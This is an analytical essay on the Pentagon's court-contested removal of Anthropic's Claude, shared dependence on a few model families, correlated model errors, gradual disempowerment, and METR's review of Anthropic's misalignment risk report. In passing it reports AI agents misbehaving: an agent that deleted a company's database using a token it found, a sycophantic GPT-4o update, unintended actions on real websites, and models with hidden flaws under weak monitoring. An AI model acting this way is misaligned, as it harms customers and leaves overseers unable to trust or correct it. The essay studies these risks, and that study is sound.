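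On 25 September that court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier's good intentions make no difference under this wording. It also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and subversion rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

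The two courts disagreed less about the technology than about its implications. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the department had it. The majority in Washington answered that Anthropic shapes Claude again each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct. The military could have kept using its existing copy without Anthropic's help, but models improve every few months, so it would soon have wanted a new one, and Anthropic would have decided how that one behaved.

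Both rulings can stand because the laws define risk differently, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, which Lin considered retaliatory. Both may change on appeal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would challenge Lin's decision, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

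### Why removal took months

Installing a different model was the quick part of replacing Claude. Scientific American reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir called it simple. Turning a model off can also be fast. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. But an agency's employees can manage without a chatbot for a while, whereas Maven's users were in the middle of a war and needed a replacement before Claude was turned off.

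They also needed software that worked with the replacement. According to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built using Claude, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system. A prompt that gets a reliable summary from one model may get a worse one from another, so engineers have to test each workflow again. Code that Claude wrote, however, can keep running after the model is removed. Lin's order mentions contractors' products created with Anthropic's technology, and removing Claude would not necessarily have removed its work from those products.

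OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, but the replacement for Claude still had to pass security reviews before it could enter a classified network. Kahn said that even Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months" to get onto the Pentagon's systems.

Users then had to learn a new model's weaknesses. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts failed and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that at first they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. In target selection, that could be more dangerous than the delay. The heaviest users had the most to relearn because they had built the most customized workflows.

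There is less evidence that users resisted the change. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that some defense personnel preferred Claude Gov. In September one official told Vincent that they paid for Claude at home and got as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. But the official was comparing the commercial version of Claude with GenAI.mil, which lacked many of its features. The remark shows frustration with the government's tools, but it doesn't show that Maven's users resisted giving up Claude.

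The bureaucracy was also slow. The Air Force issued its own removal order on 21 May, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The research laboratory sent its July notice after more than half of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors had heard about the deadline earlier. Contractors then had to find where they used Claude, which was difficult because it might be inside a product they had bought from someone else.

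Contractors also received conflicting instructions. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reports that different offices, sometimes within one agency, sent forms with different deadlines and wording. On one form, a contractor could arguably have ticked either box, "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products. Large contractors wrote their own versions for their suppliers, and some asked about every supplier further down the supply chain. Many of the questionnaires cited the law on false statements, so a careless answer could have legal consequences.

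The appeals court had accepted Hegseth's choice of "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. In practice, the break left much of that inquiry to the contractors. They may be able to claim compensation from the government for the extra labor and delay, which Mayer Brown advises them to record.

### Whether Claude was gone

On 10 September Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in Maven in late September. The 10% of the work that Michael acknowledged was unfinished can't explain the difference, because he said specifically that the Maven work had moved.

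Part of the disagreement may come from what people mean by Maven, a system whose many users didn't all stop using Claude at the same time. In *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Rozouvan and Barton quote a Marine Corps officer who said on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. If most users had switched by summer but a few workflows still used Claude, Michael would have been right about most of the work but wrong to say "all". That seems more likely than either side having invented its account, but nobody has published the logs or configuration records that would settle it.

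Michael was responsible for the move and had reason to present it as complete. The BBC's sources were unnamed, so it is hard to judge how much of the system they could see. Their account is somewhat more credible than his on the last traces of Claude, because people who work with a system tend to notice leftovers that a summary for senior officials omits.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026) notes in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking as a supplier to the military. He was well placed to know what ran inside Maven, but his company had reason not to publicize problems with it.

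His statement may also be too broad. Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. If the agency still has Mythos, part of the Pentagon was adopting one Anthropic model while the rest was removing another.

The claim of little disruption rests on statements from people who wanted the move to succeed. Michael said it had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was far faster than both. He may be right, but a newer ChatGPT had an advantage if the ban had left users with an older Claude. A convincing test would give analysts the same intelligence reports with each model and compare their errors. Without such results, the best evidence for the claim is that Maven stayed in use and no major failure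 became public, though a serious failure might well be classified.

Even so, the case is evidence that an organization can remove a model after its staff have come to depend on it. Michael himself had called Claude "deeply embedded", and its users were at war. Yet most of the work had apparently moved off Claude within about six months of the designation, and nearly all of it by early October.

Other organizations may find it harder or easier to remove an agent than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon had a presidential order, contractors who feared losing their contracts, and rival suppliers eager to take the work. A hospital with a small IT department would have none of that, but it could probably install a replacement without months of security reviews. Claude's limited permissions also helped the Pentagon, because an agent with write access to many systems is harder to remove.

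### The models that took over

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other language models. Models from OpenAI and xAI took over work in Maven, and MeriTalk reports that Google's Gemini was also entering classified networks. Michael wanted several suppliers on the same terms, and in September he called the department's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. With several approved models on a network, the department could drop a supplier more quickly in future, because a replacement would already have passed its security review.

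Having three suppliers weakens each one's position and may make AI's place in the work more secure. While Claude was the only approved model, a failed negotiation with one company could have left analysts without a language model. Now all three suppliers would have to leave or fail for that to happen. The removal therefore tested the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic but not its dependence on AI. Montgomery said that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. If he is right, taking language models out of Maven would mean choosing fewer targets, hiring many more analysts or checking each target less carefully.

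The change of supplier also left part of the original dispute unsettled. Hegseth had promised that no company would restrict lawful military use. According to Scientific American, OpenAI, the first replacement, initially accepted the department's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. Those limits were similar to one of Anthropic's restrictions.

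### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon has made AI much more widely available through GenAI.mil, where personnel can use several commercial models for unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform around the end of August 2026. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Such an order can make AI part of nearly every document an office produces without giving it permission to change any records.

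The official who preferred Claude at home complained that other programs couldn't connect to GenAI.mil and that it had no access to the official's inbox, and added, "I can't build agents." The last complaint can't be true of the whole platform, because a Navy photograph published with the same article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force at Pearl Harbor on 23 July, about seven weeks before the official spoke, training sailors to build AI agents.

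The feature may have been open only to some users, or the official may have meant agents that can act in other systems. Many products use the word "agent" for a chatbot with saved instructions and a few documents. A sailor could build one to draft a maintenance report but would still have to copy the report into the maintenance system. If the official was right about the missing connections, agents on GenAI.mil could change little in September, no matter how many of them sailors built.

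That could change quickly, because the department is already teaching people to build agents, even though it has given those agents little to act on so far. Once an agent can send email or update maintenance records, replacing its model will no longer be enough to remove it. The Pentagon would also have to find the accounts and credentials that thousands of users had given their agents, which it largely didn't have to do with Claude.

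## One model family inside many organizations

When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it turned to models from OpenAI and xAI, and soon after to Google's Gemini. Most organizations making the same switch would choose from nearly the same list. Thousands of employers have therefore given access to agents built on a handful of models, so many agents could make the same mistake at once. Some researchers describe a slower process, in which many separate grants of access move influence from people to AI.

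### Three families behind most agents

Nearly all of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Among the rest, HubSpot's platform selects a model automatically, but only from OpenAI's models. A firm that uses HubSpot for marketing and ChatGPT for its staff therefore relies on OpenAI's models for both, even though it buys from two suppliers.

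Brand names often hide this overlap. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was sold as Cursor and ran on Claude, and Klarna's assistant uses OpenAI's technology. Microsoft, long OpenAI's closest partner, began offering Anthropic's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot in September 2025. A company can therefore rely on Claude without a contract with Anthropic. Some of the Pentagon's contractors had to check whether their suppliers' products used Claude.

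The Index counts products, so an agent with ten customers counts the same as one with ten thousand. The developers' own figures don't correct for this. For government customers, Anthropic counts organizations while OpenAI counts people with access, and an agency with both products appears in both totals. Outsiders can best count agent use in public code, where Claude Code leaves far more traces than any other agent.

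Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among model providers. Staufer and colleagues note that this may reduce lock-in, because a customer can change models without rebuilding the rest of the system. But it reduces overlap between organizations only if they choose different models, and they may all pick whichever one currently performs best. Concentration does have an advantage, since evaluators can examine a few models thoroughly instead of hundreds superficially.

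Agents built on different models may still share other components. Twenty of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a flaw in a popular MCP server could affect agents from several model families.

### What the copies share

Training gives a model its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Customers who use the same version of Claude use the same weights, usually on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. Their agents therefore share tendencies, such as how readily they look for another credential when one fails, so a malicious web page that tricks one firm's agent has a good chance of tricking another's.

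A developer can also change many customers' agents at once, even without changing the model's weights. Anthropic did this when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, a software change that reached users at thousands of employers who had not asked for it.

Organizations that use the same model have separate credentials, memory and instructions. Suppose an insurer and a bank use the same version of a model. When the insurer's agent works on a claim, its harness sends the model the insurer's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the insurer's tools. The bank's agent, running at the same time, receives none of this. The model has information about the claim afterwards only if the insurer's software stores it and sends it again. If the insurer's access token reached the bank's server, the server would reject it.

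Access to a thousand firms is therefore divided among the model's copies rather than held by a single actor. To act together, the copies would need a common aim and some way to coordinate, and each could still do only what its own credentials allow.

A company that serves many customers can store all their access tokens in one place. The thief who stole Drift's tokens could reach the databases of hundreds of organizations because one supplier held all the tokens. A supplier that used a different model for each customer would have been just as exposed if it had stored the tokens together.

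Copies of a model can also make the same mistakes without any contact, because they learned the same things in training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

### Ten firms and one error

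Suppose ten firms each use an agent that has a 1% chance per year of making a particular serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one firm's agent makes the error in a given year is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). The chance that all ten make it in the same year is 0.01^10, which is effectively zero.

Now suppose the error comes entirely from a fault in the model that all ten agents share. Either every agent makes the error or none does, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all ten fail are both 1%.

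Reality probably lies between these extremes. The results below assume that half of each firm's risk comes from a shared fault and half from its own circumstances.

| Source of the error | At least one firm fails | All ten fail | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 9.6% | Effectively never | 0.1 |
| Half shared, half separate | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| One shared cause | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

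The expected number of failures is the same in every row, but sharing a model concentrates them in fewer, larger incidents. This matters most when the affected organizations depend on the same help or would otherwise serve as backups for each other. A database specialist who can rescue one firm a week can't rescue ten in a day, and a customer whose bank's payment system is down can't switch to a bank that is also down.

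A shared fault is also harder to notice in advance. If a thousand firms each had a 1% chance of failure per year and their errors were independent, about ten would fail each year, and people could soon estimate the agent's risk. If the errors had one shared cause, all thousand firms would fail together, but there would be a 90% chance of a decade passing with no failures to reveal the risk.

No individual firm has much reason to prevent this, because its own risk is 1% either way. If it pays more for a less popular model, most of the benefit goes to other firms, which gain a competitor or supplier that keeps operating when they can't. A regulator, or an insurer that covers all the firms, has more reason to prevent it.

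Sharing a model also makes faults easier to fix. Once somebody finds the fault, the developer can correct it for every customer, whereas ten separate faults would each need their own repair.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

The degree of overlap in the table is an assumption, and researchers have tried to measure it by comparing models' wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% across 349 models in data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 60% across 71 models in HELM, a collection of benchmark results. Both figures were at least about double the rate expected by chance.

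Two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to have been built from the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. With other features held constant, having the same developer was associated with only about 7 percentage points more agreement in the Hugging Face data and 2 points in HELM. A firm that runs its backup agent on a different company's model therefore avoids the near-total agreement between closely related models, but the two agents will probably still share many mistakes.

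Accurate models agreed more on their errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. This is awkward for buyers, who want the best models available. Strong models may share errors partly because they get the easy questions right, so the questions they still miss are difficult or misleading for all of them.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, each with ten possible answers, to find questions that every model answered incorrectly. It found 160. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, the most common wrong answer would have drawn about 23% of them on a typical question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. All 37 models chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on six others.

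When agreement is that complete, the answer key may sometimes be wrong. A few wrong keys would not explain the pattern across all 160 questions, but they could explain some of the most striking cases.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The study suggests that the models may have learned from much the same internet text, that their developers may have trained them toward similar ideas of a helpful answer, and that their designs are alike.

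These correlations overstate how alike the models are. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who had never met but answered "50%" to every question would have identical errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Any group of sensible forecasters would show some correlation for this reason, so the figure needs to be compared with one for human forecasters before it can show much about AI. The study also found signs that the models had already seen some of the outcomes in training, which would make them right on the same questions.

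All three studies compare models' answers, but a wrong answer does damage only if the agent's permissions and limits allow it to take effect. Agents at two shops might both calculate a €60 refund as €600. If one shop's refund program blocks refunds larger than the customer's payment and the other's does not, only the second shop loses money. Similarly, PocketOS lost its database because its agent found a particular token in a particular file. Differences in permissions and limits should make damage less correlated across firms than the models' mistakes are, and a firm can control its own permissions and limits far more easily than it can control the model.

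### Bad updates and withdrawn suppliers

One flawed model update has already reached a very large number of users at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The harm was limited because ChatGPT mostly gave people text to read. The same tendency in an agent that approves expense claims could have cost many employers money within days.

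Ordinary software provides a more serious precedent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike corrected the update quickly, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A faulty model would be easier to replace, because the developer can switch its servers back to the previous version. But undoing what agents had done in the meantime would be much harder, since each customer would have to search its own records for bad changes.

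A model can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality. President Trump's order in February 2026 took Claude away from federal agencies that had no complaints about it. Staufer and colleagues list price changes, service outages and updates that make a model less safe as shocks that could affect many agents at once.

Financial regulators worry that firms will depend on the same AI suppliers and make similar decisions. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, named dependence on a few service providers among the main vulnerabilities. It also warned that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk.

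The second concern is harder to deal with. A bank can prepare for an outage by keeping a second supplier ready, and it will know at once when to switch. But if its model and its rivals' models all underestimate the risk of the same kind of loan, nothing stops working. The banks keep lending, and their similar results may even reassure them, until the borrowers default.

### Many handovers without a plan

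All of these risks involve a fault of some kind. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Voting and consumer choice are the visible reasons that governments and economies serve people. Kulveit and colleagues think it is at least as important that these institutions can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate if a ruler mistreats them.

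Institutions depend less on people as AI takes over the work. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that lets its AI decide faster, so even a manager who dislikes the change feels pressure to follow. People also stop learning skills they expect a machine to take over, so fewer of them can do the work later. Each decision to delegate can be reasonable for the person who makes it, but as these decisions accumulate, people's consent and labor matter less, and institutions have less reason to serve them.

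Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states funded by oil revenue, whose governments need little tax from their citizens and can ignore them. If AI companies generated most of a country's taxable profits, its government might come to ignore voters in the same way.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another, such as a government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, would only move the problem. Citizens would depend on the state for money, and because the state would need them less, they would have to rely on its continued goodwill. Companies could also spend some of their AI profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

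None of this requires an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can occur while each system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". They describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, and a more severe one, in which people can no longer obtain basic necessities. They consider the second a possible route to human extinction.

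*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. The usual tests make it hard to guard against this risk, because examining one model before its release reveals little about the combined effect of a million separate decisions to use it. According to the paper, much of the work will probably fall to those who manage how AI enters society and make sure that people's needs are still met.

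### Divided, supervised and replaceable

Separating credentials is a good answer to the fear of a coordinated takeover, but it hardly addresses the argument Kulveit and colleagues make. Their argument requires only that the insurer and the bank each delegate for their own reasons, even if their agents never cooperate. Separate ownership does help in another way, because each owner can change course independently. When Klarna found that it had cut too many jobs, it could hire people again without anyone else's agreement.

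Supervision is a stronger reply in principle, because it is hard to say that people have lost influence while they set an agent's goals and approve its important actions. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven plainly dangerous commands, so requiring approval doesn't guarantee that anyone is exercising judgment. Rules that software enforces, such as AWS's list of permitted operations, are more dependable. Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list, and people can keep making that decision even if agents do all the work.

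Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate how often careful firms outcompete careless ones. They expect companies with strict oversight to fall behind, but PocketOS's customers lost their reservations on a busy weekend, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's bad advice. Where a firm bears the cost of its agent's mistakes, oversight can be in its commercial interest. The pressure to remove oversight is more dangerous where someone else bears the loss, as when a benefits office saves staff time and a claimant loses her rent money. Liability rules can therefore weaken that pressure, at least for harm that a court can trace to one decision.

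When the Pentagon removed Claude, other models took over the work. The case shows that an institution can replace a model it relies on, but not that it can manage without AI. Klarna could switch its assistant to another company's model far more easily than it could find 850 trained people. An institution could better test reversibility by switching its agents off for a day, as Nubank shut down servers in its disaster exercise, and seeing what the staff can still do.

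*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to the argument on different grounds. It points out that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because building advanced models takes chip factories, power stations and political permission, and a society in which millions of people were losing their livelihoods might not keep supplying all three. A government could halt the process for good or bad reasons, and the result might be a violent crisis instead of a smooth decline.

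The disagreement depends partly on facts that researchers could collect. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI spends without supervision. A rough version of the second figure exists for x402, where agents had spent slightly more than $50 million by August 2026, though much of that may have circulated among linked wallets. The total is tiny compared with any national economy. Labor's share of US output is another useful measure. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60%, where it has stayed for more than a century, so the economy's dependence on human work, which they fear will be lost, was still largely intact when they wrote.

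These measures suggest that the process is at most in its early stages. They don't refute the argument, which concerns AI that can do almost everything people do. A company that hands over bookkeeping keeps its influence if its managers still understand the accounts. If the next generation of managers never learns them, the company may lose that influence, but the measures could look much the same for years.

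### Why METR judged the risk low

Kulveit and colleagues leave aside the older fear that a model might pursue aims its developer never intended. That possibility deserves separate attention because one model family is inside so many organizations, and copies with the same weights would probably have the same hidden flaw.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is unlikely. The company considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, undetected flaw that is present in all circumstances. It takes flaws that appear only in certain circumstances more seriously, but expects little harm from them. It also believes that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed.

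Anthropic considers its models less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use, even across many firms with separate credentials, than through its own internal use, where Claude writes most of the code. That ranking makes sense because a model inside Anthropic works close to the systems that produce and monitor its successors, unlike a copy in an insurer's claims department. The ranking applies only to catastrophes, not to far smaller losses like PocketOS's, which was still a disaster for the company and its customers.

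The research group METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the review as doubting the method but agreeing that the risk is low. The reason for that agreement is just as important, because limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives.

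METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If monitoring is weak, a lack of recorded incidents is poor evidence of safety.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight." They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. The reviewers' willingness to criticize Anthropic makes their agreement more credible, but that agreement covers only the models Anthropic had in the summer of 2026. Standing access that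 a customer grants today may still be in force when the developer puts a stronger model behind the same credential.
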